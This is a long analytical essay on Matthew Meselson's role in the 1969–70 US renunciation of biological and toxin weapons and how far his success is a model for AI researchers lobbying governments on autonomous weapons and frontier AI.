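# How far Matthew Meselson's success against biological weapons is a model for AI researchers who lobby governments

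## What Meselson achieved and why AI researchers cite it

Matthew Meselson, born in 1930, is an American molecular biologist at Harvard University. Biologists know him for the Meselson–Stahl experiment, which demonstrated how DNA copies itself. He is also known for his long campaign against biological weapons, which are living organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, prepared to cause disease in people, animals or crops. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme without waiting for a treaty or for other countries to do the same, a step known as renunciation. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans such weapons worldwide, opened for signature in 1972. According to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018), former US defense secretary Ashton Carter has said that Meselson is responsible for the treaty "more than any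 other person in the world."

Some AI researchers now point to the episode as evidence that scientists can get governments to stop a dangerous technology. The strength of that evidence depends on what Meselson did and how much he contributed to the result.

### From a summer job to a petition

In the summer of 1963 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then two years old, hired Meselson as a consultant and told him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He recalled at 94, in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, that he knew nothing about those, so he asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. With a top secret clearance, he read the agency's files, asked the CIA what other countries were doing, and toured Fort Detrick, the Army's biological warfare centre in Maryland. A colonel there showed him a building for growing anthrax spores and said the spores would be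 cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson decided that a cheap strategic weapon was the last thing the United States should want to introduce.

Meselson wrote a critical report for the agency, which filed it away. Primack and von Hippel (1974) report in *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare* that he had included a lot of secret information to give it authority, and came to think that the secrecy had only kept people from reading it. Meanwhile, spending on chemical and biological weapons more than tripled under Kennedy and reached $300 million a year by 1964.

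For the next few years Meselson worked quietly, as a consultant to the agency and at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from many countries discussed disarmament. He worried that publicity about American weapons would make other governments want their own. By 1966, with American forces using herbicides and tear gas on a huge scale in Vietnam, he had changed his mind, and he and his Harvard colleague John Edsall began a petition to President Lyndon Johnson.

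Some accounts date this petition to 1966, when it was gathering signatures, and others, including Harvard Magazine's, to 1967, when it was delivered. In a letter of 30 August 1966, Meselson (1966) described the plan to Paul Doty, the Harvard chemist who had got him the job in 1963. The organisers would send a copy to the president's science adviser at once, do a mass mailing and inform the press in mid-September, and formally deliver the petition some weeks later. They approached well-known moderates first, expecting more liberal scientists to follow. Twenty-two people signed the first version. *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that the total had passed 5,000 by 21 December (Kramer, 1966). The petition was delivered to the White House on 14 February 1967.

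The signers asked Johnson for a White House study of policy on chemical and biological weapons, an end to the use of anti-personnel and anti-crop chemicals in Vietnam, and a declaration that the United States would not be the first to use chemical or biological weapons. They did not ask him to destroy the biological stockpile or close the programme.

Kramer reported in *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare* that four of the scientists spent an hour and a half with Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, and a senior arms control official. Hornig was sympathetic. That afternoon he wrote the president a secret memo, *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1967), suggesting a public statement of "no first use", with exceptions for riot gases and herbicides. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had already agreed with such a statement,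 but without an urgent reason he would not press for it against the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Hornig put two options at the foot of the memo for Johnson to approve or reject, but Johnson marked neither.

### 1968 and 1969

An Army nerve gas test made the issue urgent. On 13 March 1968, gas from the test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah drifted off the range, and more than 6,000 sheep died within three days. The Army at first refused to admit it had been testing anything and took fourteen months to accept blame. The journalist Seymour Hersh published a well-documented book on the weapons in spring 1968, and by February 1969 both CBS and NBC had run documentaries.

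Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, watched the NBC programme with his wife. When she asked what he knew about the subject, he admitted that he knew nothing. Two months later he learned by chance that the Army planned to send about 800 railway cars of obsolete poison gas across the country and sink it at sea. McCarthy telephoned Meselson, who showed little concern until he heard how much nerve gas was on the trains. Meselson then joined a National Academy of Sciences panel on the plan, and the Army backed down two days after the panel reported.

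On 30 April 1969 Meselson briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session. The transcript, published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), shows how little the senators knew. William Fulbright, the chairman, checked that "lethal" meant killing. Another senator asked whether an aerosol was something you buy in a can. Meselson described the seven standard chemical agents, then explained that biological agents were of little use on a battlefield because victims take a day or more to fall ill. He also told the senators that American policy had lacked far-sighted analysis, partly because secrecy had shielded the programmes from Congress.

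On the same day, Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for a study of the whole subject. Kissinger's office ordered the review on 28 May, an interdepartmental group reported on 10 November, and the National Security Council, where the president's senior advisers meet, discussed it on 18 November. At that meeting General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping biological weapons and found almost no support. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) contains the declassified papers.

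On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up all forms of biological warfare, get rid of its stocks, and confine research to defence. It would keep its chemical arsenal but would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals. Nixon also promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of both kinds of weapon in war. The United States had signed the Protocol but never ratified it. In February 1970 he extended the ban on biological weapons to toxin weapons, which use poisons that living things produce but chemists could in principle also make.

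Nixon had also endorsed a British draft treaty on biological weapons, which grew into the BWC. More than 100 nations signed it in 1972, and it came into force in 1975, the year the United States ratified both it and the Geneva Protocol. Parties to the BWC may not develop, make or stockpile biological or toxin weapons, though research for defence remains legal. The Soviet Union joined but secretly carried on making the weapons. The BWC has no inspection system, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, which provides for inspections, including of industry. Diplomats spent years negotiating a system for the BWC, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the Bush administration rejected the result.

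### How much of it was Meselson's doing

Wampler points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. Historians have had to reconstruct it from memos and other people's recollections, and they disagree about what mattered most.

There is a good case that public pressure mattered. Laird asked for the review because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare*, published the week after the public learned of the review, described congressional investigators emboldened by press reports and alarmed about the gas trains. That summer the Senate Armed Services Committee cut all the money for developing offensive chemical and biological weapons. Nixon also plainly wanted the credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could never have done it.

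The dates make it hard to trace the review to Meselson's testimony. Primack and von Hippel place Nixon's order in June 1969 and present it as a response to growing interest in Congress. But Nixon gave the order three weeks before the press reported it, and the public could not read the testimony until 23 June. Meselson testified in a closed hearing on the same day that Laird wrote, so Laird can hardly have been reacting to it.

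But pressure alone does not explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons, because the scandals over the sheep and the trains involved nerve gas, which he kept. Diplomacy explains the choice better. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, judging that a narrower ban stood more chance, and the United States had to respond. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled policy, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Even Fulbright gave the British proposal and a new UN study as his reasons for calling Meselson. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests two more motives. Nixon may have wanted to persuade poorer countries that the weapons were not worth having,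 and he was under heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam. Still, the United States could have turned the British down if it had valued its biological weapons, since it had stayed out of the Geneva Protocol for 44 years without much trouble.

Scientific advice gave Nixon grounds for thinking that he was giving up very little. The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists, recommended that summer that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pressed the recommendation on Kissinger in October. By mid-November Laird himself wanted to keep only defensive work.

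Evidence from the time suggests that Meselson was not a member of that committee, though some later accounts say he was. The biographical sketch in the Senate transcript lists one government role, consultant to the arms control agency since 1963, and Primack and von Hippel, who interviewed him, wrote that he "did not participate directly" in the review. He worked from outside, circulating papers, organising a summer conference with Doty, and writing for Kissinger, a friend from Harvard. Wampler credits him with studies for Kissinger on the high risk and limited use of biological weapons, but the documentary evidence for these is limited. The two titles that the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists as written for Kissinger concern toxins and the Geneva Protocol.

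Scientists' advice was probably necessary for the decision but not sufficient. It was almost certainly not sufficient, because in 1967 Johnson had a milder request with 5,000 signatures, the support of seventeen Nobel laureates and a willing science adviser, and he did nothing. By 1969 there was a new president with no stake in his predecessors' build-up, Congress had begun paying attention, and Britain had proposed a draft treaty. Meselson seems to agree that the timing mattered, since he told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was fortunate the issue came up for full review when it did.

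It is harder to show that the advice was necessary. Without it, Nixon would have had to overrule the Joint Chiefs for the sake of good publicity, which seems unlikely. But the science committee gave the same advice as Meselson and might well have done so without him, so he probably had less influence on the November decision than Carter's tribute implies. The toxin decision is better evidence of his influence.

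Much of what we know about that influence also comes from Meselson. Primack and von Hippel relied on interviews with him, and they say they emphasized his part to show what one person can do. In the Statecraft interview, he was an old man recalling events from more than fifty years earlier. He was fairly modest: "you can't really be sure why things happen in the world."

### The comparison with AI

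Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the comparison in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. Russell wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decisions. He fears that small armed drones will become cheap weapons of mass destruction. The American and British governments oppose a treaty, and Russell hopes to persuade them with an argument "that they in fact have already accepted." American biologists and chemists, he writes, warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread. President Nixon became convinced that the weapons would reduce American security and renounced them, and Britain helped to start the treaty banning them.

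The events Russell describes all happened, but he leaves out Johnson's silence, the sheep and the angry Congress, so a reader could easily think that the letter changed US policy by itself. He also uses the precedent narrowly, to argue for a ban on one kind of weapon on grounds of national self-interest. He does not apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few private companies build mainly to sell.

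Russell has already tried most of what Meselson tried. In 2015 he and his allies launched an open letter that 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed. The number of researchers was close to the number of people who signed Meselson's petition to Johnson. Russell also led a delegation to the White House, spoke at the United Nations, and helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film that millions watched. By the time of the essay, 30 countries supported a treaty, but the United States and Russia were blocking any discussion of a binding one. A defender of the comparison can fairly reply that Meselson's petition also looked like a failure in 1968.

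The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and helped pay for *Slaughterbots*, also honoured Meselson. It gave him its annual award in 2019, and its co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, interviewed him for its podcast that year. Since then, AI researchers have asked governments for more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have endorsed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed people at nearly all mental tasks. A precedent for stopping a technology would be most useful to a campaign this ambitious, but Russell's essay does not extend Meselson's example to a ban on superintelligence.

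Meselson has been cautious about drawing lessons from his career. When the Statecraft interviewer asked what chemical and biological deterrence could teach people who worry about AI and other threats, he objected to the word "deterrence", because he had always argued "don't have it in the first place," and he said nothing about AI. Asked later what his career could teach people working to stop the spread of other weapons, he answered "Go to the top," but doubted that most people could, since he had the advantage of knowing Kissinger. He also thought it best not to write about biological weapons at all, in case a warning gives somebody the idea. AI researchers who publish open letters go against that advice, as Meselson himself did when he timed his petition for the press.

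As an argument, the comparison goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists' advocacy helped to persuade the United States to give up biological weapons in 1969.
2. It worked because of four features of the situation:
   - **Value.** The government had little to lose by giving the weapons up.
   - **Decision-makers.** One person could order a halt.
   - **Access.** Scientists could learn the secret facts and get their advice to that person.
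   - **Attribution.** If someone broke the ban, there was a fair chance of establishing what had happened and who was responsible.
3. AI researchers who lobby governments today are in a similar position on all four.
4. So their advocacy can work too.

The first step is sound if "helped to persuade" is read literally. The conclusion is also modest, since it claims only that advocacy can work, and an analogy can hold despite a few differences. The analogy would be much weaker if AI differed on a feature that Meselson's success depended on and that nothing else could replace.

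## What governments had to give up: military value then, commercial value now

Meselson believed he had an argument that nobody in government could answer. As he remembers it in Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson* (2025), it came to him in the taxi back to Washington from Fort Detrick in 1963. He was still making it in 1969 and 1970. In full it goes like this:

1. Biological weapons are cheap, and much easier to make than nuclear weapons.
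2. The United States already has nuclear weapons to deter a strategic attack, so it gains almost nothing from biological ones.
3. Poorer countries have no nuclear weapons, so a cheap way to kill people on a similar scale would help them most.
4. If the United States develops biological weapons, other countries are more likely to develop them too.
5. So the American programme makes the United States less safe.

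The argument appeals only to American self-interest. As a biologist, Meselson also disliked the weapons because he expected biology to produce far nastier ones, such as agents that could sterilise people or alter their minds. He thought officials would care more about how cheap the weapons were.

Meselson took the power of biological weapons seriously. In a talk at MIT in March 1969, he cited an American field manual, according to which one fighter plane could spray enough agent to kill half the people across 300 square miles. He could still call the weapons useless to Americans, because the United States could already do that kind of damage with nuclear weapons. They were a grave threat in other hands because they could give poor countries the same ability.

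The claim that American weapons encourage other countries to develop their own is the hardest to check. Meselson was making it by November 1966, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Meselson Says U.S. Policy Spurs Propagation of Biological Weaponry* (1966). The people running the programme replied that they had to make the weapons because the Russians were going to. The Soviet Union continued its programme after the United States stopped, which counts against Meselson's claim. But his case for stopping didn't depend on it. If nuclear weapons could deter a Soviet germ attack, the United States lost little by stopping first, whatever the Soviets did, which is why Nixon could act without waiting for a treaty.

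### How much the military wanted the weapons

Fort Detrick could invent a weapon, but one of the armed services had to buy it, and Meselson told Statecraft that buyers were very hard to find. Air Force planners need to know how many aircraft to send, which depends on the dose that infects a person. Researchers had anthrax data only from monkeys. The Army measured the human dose for tularemia, a bacterial disease, by infecting hundreds of Seventh-day Adventist volunteers and treating them when symptoms appeared. Even then, as far as Meselson knew, the Air Force didn't buy the tularemia weapon.

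Meselson probably overstates how little military value biological weapons had. He doubted that the military had ever formally adopted one, but the papers that Wampler collected list more than 200 pounds of anthrax and 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin in the American stocks. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology adds that secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a mass scale. In 1964, a retired head of the programme argued that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe.

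Accounts of what the Joint Chiefs wanted also conflict. Time's *Banning the Germs*, published the week after Nixon's announcement, reported that the Pentagon had insisted on matching the Soviets and that Nixon rebuffed the generals. Meselson thinks the chiefs were mostly defending the principle that they should never set a precedent by giving anything up. Their position on toxins fits his version. They wanted to keep the right to use toxins, but thought only one, which disables people without killing them, was worth further research. He thinks they took this position because they referred such questions to the officer in charge of the Chemical Corps and presented his answer as their own.

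Both accounts can be true. The chiefs opposed renunciation, but they would have opposed losing any other option in much the same way, and the defense secretary did not back them.

### What Nixon kept

At MIT, Meselson applied his argument to chemical weapons as well, saying that for a country like the United States both kinds were "the worst imaginable strategic weapons." Nixon accepted this about biological weapons but kept the chemical ones. The same scientists were making the same argument to him about both, so something else must explain the difference. The British draft treaty, which covered only biological weapons, explains part of it, and military value probably explains much of the rest.

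Even Meselson's allies distinguished between biological and chemical weapons. In July 1969 he and Doty chaired a conference of 29 scientists, lawyers and disarmament experts. According to a summary that was sent to Kissinger and survives among Meselson's papers, the participants judged that biological agents added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, but thought a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable as long as the Soviets had one. Laird also wanted to keep the two apart, and at a staff meeting that summer he told officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped together two separate programmes, according to the U.S. State Department.

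Tear gas is the most telling case, because American troops were using it every day. In *Tear Gas in Vietnam and the Return of Poison Gas*, Meselson (1970) put the total used in Vietnam at 15 million pounds, enough to cover the whole country more than once. He warned senators that its use could bring back lethal gas, which would help guerrillas more than Americans. A rocket of the type the Viet Cong fired into Saigon would kill over an area up to 100 times larger if it were filled with nerve gas.

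In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that the Geneva Protocol banned all chemical weapons, including those used against plants. Only Portugal and Australia voted with the United States, which kept using tear gas anyway. On the evening of Nixon's announcement, Kissinger had already told Meselson by telephone that he didn't expect a major decision on chemical warfare until the war was over.

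The government gave up the weapons its armed services barely wanted, kept the nerve gas they wanted in reserve, and put off any decision about the gas they were using. Meselson won outright only where the government had little to lose, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to repeat his success.

### Frontier AI under the same argument

Frontier AI is expensive to build. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, October 2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, but no poor country could afford even a small part of it.

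Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can copy and run it. Russell made a similar point in evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), calling attempts to contain the spread of software probably futile. So Meselson's premise about cheapness is false for building the best models but much closer to true for copying existing ones.

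The comparison is weakest here because the United States already had a better alternative to biological weapons. Nuclear weapons gave it all the deterrence that anthrax could have provided. It has nothing that can replace frontier AI, and a government that halted development would give up a large part of its economy's planned growth. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, November 2026). The 1964 budget for chemical and biological weapons was roughly $3 billion a year in today's money. That programme had no paying customers, so closing it mainly saved the government money.

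Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so AI's commercial value is arguably still speculative. But the company has also promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The suppliers expecting that money would object if a president ordered a halt, whether or not AI ever pays for itself.

Armed forces want AI too, and they never wanted Fort Detrick's biological weapons as much. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that by 2022 more than a dozen countries were developing highly capable autonomous weapons. He cites a UN report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

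Meselson's premise about weaker states also fails for now, because a technology that needs data centres on this scale favours whoever can pay for them. The premise may already hold for particular uses of AI, and it could hold more widely as capable models spread, but his conclusion does not follow for frontier AI as a whole.

### Russell's campaign against small autonomous weapons

Russell chose autonomous weapons, a use of AI that fits the argument much better. In 2015 he spoke in Geneva at a UN meeting on conventional weapons, which had invited him to explain what autonomy meant, whether such weapons were feasible, and the arguments for and against them. Campaigners for a ban thought the weapons could be 20 to 30 years away, but his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops."

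He doubted that moral arguments would persuade the governments that mattered, so he appealed to their self-interest. A drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Since nobody has to steer the drones, a few people could launch them all. In 2023 he told the Lords committee that such weapons might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, and spread as widely as the AK-47. He called this the same argument that the biologists had put to Johnson.

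The talk made Russell very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British. These reactions fit poorly with his argument, because if cheap drones help weak states most, Cuba should want them and the United States should want the ban.

Russell suspects that the Americans and British were thinking of their military lead. He told the Lords that much of the debate rests on a "sole ownership fallacy", the assumption that only one's own side and its allies will have the weapons. People do make this mistake, but the two governments may instead have understood the risk and decided that the weapons were worth having. The war in Ukraine makes that more plausible. Russell described how drones that drop grenades into trenches and drones that guide artillery had made attacks there more accurate. People were still piloting those drones, but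 no army had comparable evidence that anthrax was useful.

The two governments officially give other reasons. They argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by identifying targets more accurately. When AI researchers asked Britain to consider a ban, Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, replied in 2016 that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define." Russell thinks the British define autonomy so strictly that they have renounced only weapons that may never exist. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021 and issued a political declaration in February 2023. Russell told the Lords that almost all of the declaration's requirements would apply equally well to making sandwiches.

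He expected the diplomacy to move from Geneva to the UN General Assembly, where a few countries cannot block a majority. The Assembly has since passed resolutions on the subject, but they are not binding, and in late 2026 there is still no treaty. Eleven years have passed since Russell's talk, compared with the six between Meselson's visit to Fort Detrick and Nixon's announcement.

One possible compromise is closer to what Nixon did. In late 2019, supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons met at Max Tegmark's house and discussed outlawing only those below a certain weight and explosive payload. The major powers could then keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell considers this better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill. The compromise probably has a better chance than a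 full ban. But both sides in Ukraine have found small drones useful, so armies would still give up more than they did with anthrax.

### What industry wanted in Meselson's own field

Commercial interests do not always defeat a ban. In the 1920s, parts of the American chemical industry joined the Army Chemical Corps, the American Chemical Society and the American Legion in a lobby that kept the Senate from approving the Geneva Protocol. By the time of the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations, the industry had changed sides. Monsanto and DuPont lent the American team staff who helped work out what inspectors could see and whether they could take samples.

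Meselson puts this down mainly to public relations. After Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about the harm pesticides do, "chemistry" had become a bad word, and DuPont dropped "through chemistry" from its slogan, "better things for better living through chemistry." The companies also wanted to make sure the treaty contained nothing that would really hurt them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not make the chemical industry give up its business, because it bans chemicals according to their purpose. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War, but it is also used to make many plastics, so companies still sell it by the ton. The industry did have to accept inspectors and some risk to its trade secrets.

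The talks on inspections for the BWC went worse, and Meselson blames a misunderstanding about the drug industry. He told Statecraft that PhRMA, the industry's trade association, assumed factory visits would be bad for its members and never asked their chief executives. In the Digital Watch conversation he blamed a single self-appointed spokeswoman, who he said was lying. After the talks collapsed, he had lunch with Roy Vagelos, the former head of Merck, who told him that the company would have welcomed inspectors because making a drug is a small part of its cost and Merck could sue anyone who copied it.

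This story is weak evidence. Vagelos was one executive, and he had retired from Merck in 1994, around the time the negotiations started, so it is not surprising that nobody had consulted him. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, the diplomat who interviewed Meselson for Digital Watch, raised another explanation, that the United States would have killed any agreement once George W. Bush became president and John Bolton took charge of arms control. The draft also still had 1,244 square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

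The Bush administration gave three reasons, according to Wampler. It doubted that inspectors could verify compliance, wanted to protect its biological defence research, and worried about confidential business information. Industry's supposed objection therefore mattered to some extent. But the other two reasons would probably have been enough, and an endorsement from Merck would not have answered either.

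The chemical industry's example is encouraging for a ban on some misuse of AI, but much less so for a ban on superintelligence, because several companies are trying to build it. Inspections would also be harder for AI companies to accept. Vagelos was willing to open Merck's factories but not its research laboratories, and AI companies keep most of their secrets in research.

### Uncontrollable systems and narrow bans

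A defender of the comparison can reply that an AI system nobody can control is worth nothing to its owner. Military planners disliked biological weapons partly because they could not predict the effects, and an uncontrollable superintelligence would be far worse. A government that believed this would not need a substitute for superintelligence, and it would have a reason to stop developing it even if its rivals carried on.

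I think it's fair to call this the best argument the campaigners have, but it depends on persuading governments before the system exists.

The armed services had learned from their own planning that germs were hard to use. By contrast, each step towards superintelligence has so far given AI developers and their customers something they can sell or use. A company that expects to keep control of superintelligence will also expect enormous rewards from it. To counter that view, scientists would have to supply strong evidence that control will fail.

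The other possible reply is that a ban can target a narrow use and leave the rest of the technology alone, as Nixon's decision and the CWC both did. Two events in 2026 tested this approach.

The heads of rival AI companies signed an open letter about biological weapons made with AI's help. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the signers, along with the AI heads of Google DeepMind and Meta. The signers warn that AI may erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept such weapons from people who would use them. This renews Meselson's fear of a cheap weapon, because AI could make one easier to produce. The signers ask for a law requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, check their customers and keep records. The law would place no limits on AI models. Rival companies can evidently agree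 on a narrow measure, at least when another industry bears most of the cost. DuPont and Monsanto went further by helping to design inspections of their own plants.

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography (summarised in Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

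Meselson's premises fit this case fairly well. The United States already has expert codebreakers, it depends heavily on encryption, and a cheap way to break codes would help weaker states and criminals most. The government seems to have acted quickly once it saw a threat to its own security, even though two of the country's most valuable companies owned the research.

But the companies did not announce a pause. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) argued against slowing down at all, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

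The NSA reportedly wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. It apparently wanted the research to continue under its oversight, whereas Meselson wanted the United States to renounce biological weapons entirely.

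## Who can order a halt, and whether scientists can reach them

The NSA reportedly asked two companies for a pause, and neither announced one. Nixon needed no one's agreement to end the biological weapons programme, because the Army ran Fort Detrick and he commanded the Army. He ended it with a secret three-page memo.

A scientist who wants to stop something needs to get the attention of someone with the power to stop it. Meselson told Statecraft that he saw this in 1963, when he had an argument he considered irrefutable and only the president could act on it. Getting a result took him six years and a change of president.

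Even a president's order may not be fully obeyed. According to Wampler, Senate investigators learned in 1975 that the CIA had violated Nixon's ban by keeping a small stock of toxins and biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. But nobody openly defied the ban or took Nixon to court over it.

### How Meselson reached the White House

Meselson had a top secret clearance and got into Fort Detrick, but he couldn't get a hearing at the White House. William Foster, the director of the arms control agency, liked his idea and suggested that McGeorge Bundy look into it. Bundy was the White House national security adviser, the job Kissinger later held. He was also Meselson's friend and, as a dean at Harvard, had hired him. Bundy replied that his people were awfully busy and told the agency to look into it.

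Officials began to read what Meselson had written only after the West German defence minister asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons stored in his country. That request went straight to the secretaries of state and defense.

Meselson and Kissinger became friends partly because they worked in neighboring buildings at Harvard and ate lunch in the same kitchen. Both were getting divorced. Meselson joined Kissinger's monthly arms control seminar and drove him around at a Pugwash meeting in Europe, because Kissinger had no car. Shortly before Nixon took office, they ran into each other at an airport in Boston. Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?" and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

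The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) places the airport meeting after Nixon had asked Kissinger to explore the subject. If Meselson's order of events is right instead, he may have helped put the subject on Kissinger's agenda. Either way, Laird asked for the formal review.

Meselson also wrote a plan on a yellow pad for getting the president to act, modeled on the protocol of materials and steps that biologists write before an experiment. He had no way to see Nixon, so he planned to stay in close contact with Kissinger. In Congress he would start with the young aides who help write bills and speeches, because they were easy to see and always wanted something for their bosses.

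The list of his 1969 letters in the Meselson Archive fits this account well. He wrote to senators' aides and to journalists at The Washington Post, CBS and Science. He corresponded with Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff, who later wrote Kissinger a briefing on toxins. Between 13 and 19 November, the week before Nixon's announcement, eight senators wrote to him about the conference on chemical and biological warfare. He had chosen to work from outside the government, and on the day of Nixon's inauguration he wrote to decline a position in the new administration.

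Meselson says he gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and that Kissinger passed it to Nixon, who became interested in biological weapons as a result. The archive lists a letter of 23 June 1969 in which Kissinger thanks Meselson for the book. But Kissinger's office had ordered the review almost four weeks earlier, so the novel probably didn't prompt it.

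### The toxin decision of February 1970

Nixon's announcement in November 1969 left toxins unsettled. Bacteria make botulinum toxin, but the toxin itself is a chemical that cannot reproduce or spread from person to person. According to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, Nixon ordered a separate study of what to do about them. Officials ended up with three options:

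1. Keep the right to have toxin weapons, however they are made.
2. Give up toxins made by living organisms, but allow those that chemists make.
3. Give up all toxin weapons and do only defensive research.

As Meselson remembers it, the Joint Chiefs wanted the first option, Laird the second and the State Department the third. Kissinger's paper for Nixon and Lee DuBridge's *Memorandum From the President’s Science Adviser (DuBridge)* both recommended the second. DuBridge thought that option would satisfy most of Nixon's critics, because the Army would no longer need its germ factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas.

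On 20 January 1970, Meselson sent Kissinger a paper titled *What Policy for Toxins?* He argued that the government should ask which policy on toxins served its aims, rather than try to settle the matter by definition, and he considered three aims in turn.

He assessed the military need for toxins by comparing them with the nerve agents the United States already had. Nerve agents act quickly and get through the skin, so enemy troops have to wear cumbersome suits. A gas mask is enough against toxins, because they don't get through the skin. A more poisonous weapon would mean fewer tons to transport, but a chemical war in Europe would take only some tens of tons of nerve agent munitions a day, while American forces were already using thousands of tons of munitions a day in Vietnam.

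On arms control, Meselson repeated his old argument about cheap weapons. He added that a toxin programme would need secret laboratories and a large production plant, and that these would give other countries an excuse to continue with germ weapons.

The last section was about "maintaining the authority and credibility of the President." Meselson warned that a toxin programme would lose Nixon the praise he had just won, and he quoted a Washington Post editorial of 9 January: "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism."

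Meselson told Statecraft that Kissinger was in Key Biscayne, Florida, with Nixon one evening and couldn't find the paper. Kissinger phoned Meselson, who was out at dinner, and then Paul Doty, who couldn't find his copy either. Late that night Kissinger called Doty again to say that they had found the paper and that Nixon had decided to prohibit toxins however they were made. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president, and that nobody cared about toxins anyway.

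The documents support much of this. The paper and its covering letter survive, including the section on credibility. Kissinger and the science adviser both preferred the middle option, so the outcome was not certain in advance.

Meselson's memory is less reliable on details. He recalled the editorial's question as "How can the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism?", but Nixon had not renounced nerve gas. He also said that the paper contained nothing about toxins' lack of military value, though that was its first conclusion. In the same interview he credited Ronald Reagan with a missile defence plan from Nixon's time. These slips are forgivable at 94, and none affects the main claim.

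A bigger difficulty is that other people were making the same argument. Gerard Smith, Foster's successor, recommended complete renunciation to Kissinger in his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*. He warned that keeping the toxin option would undermine "even the credibility" of the November announcement. Nixon could have got the idea from Smith or from the newspaper. The evidence that he got it from Meselson is what Kissinger told him, and Kissinger may have wanted to please a friend.

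Still, Meselson probably made a difference to the toxin decision. Kissinger went looking for his paper on the night Nixon decided, and there is no evidence that strong for the November decision. Meselson's expertise and his friendship with Kissinger got the paper read, but the passage that reportedly persuaded Nixon was a newspaper's joke about typhoid, which contained no secret information and hardly any biology. The stakes were also low, since even the Joint Chiefs saw little use for toxins.

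### Who could halt frontier AI

Private companies own the leading AI models, so an American president cannot cancel them as Nixon cancelled the work at Fort Detrick. A president can stop federal agencies from buying AI or paying for research on it, and can restrict exports of AI chips. President Biden went somewhat further in 2023 with an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

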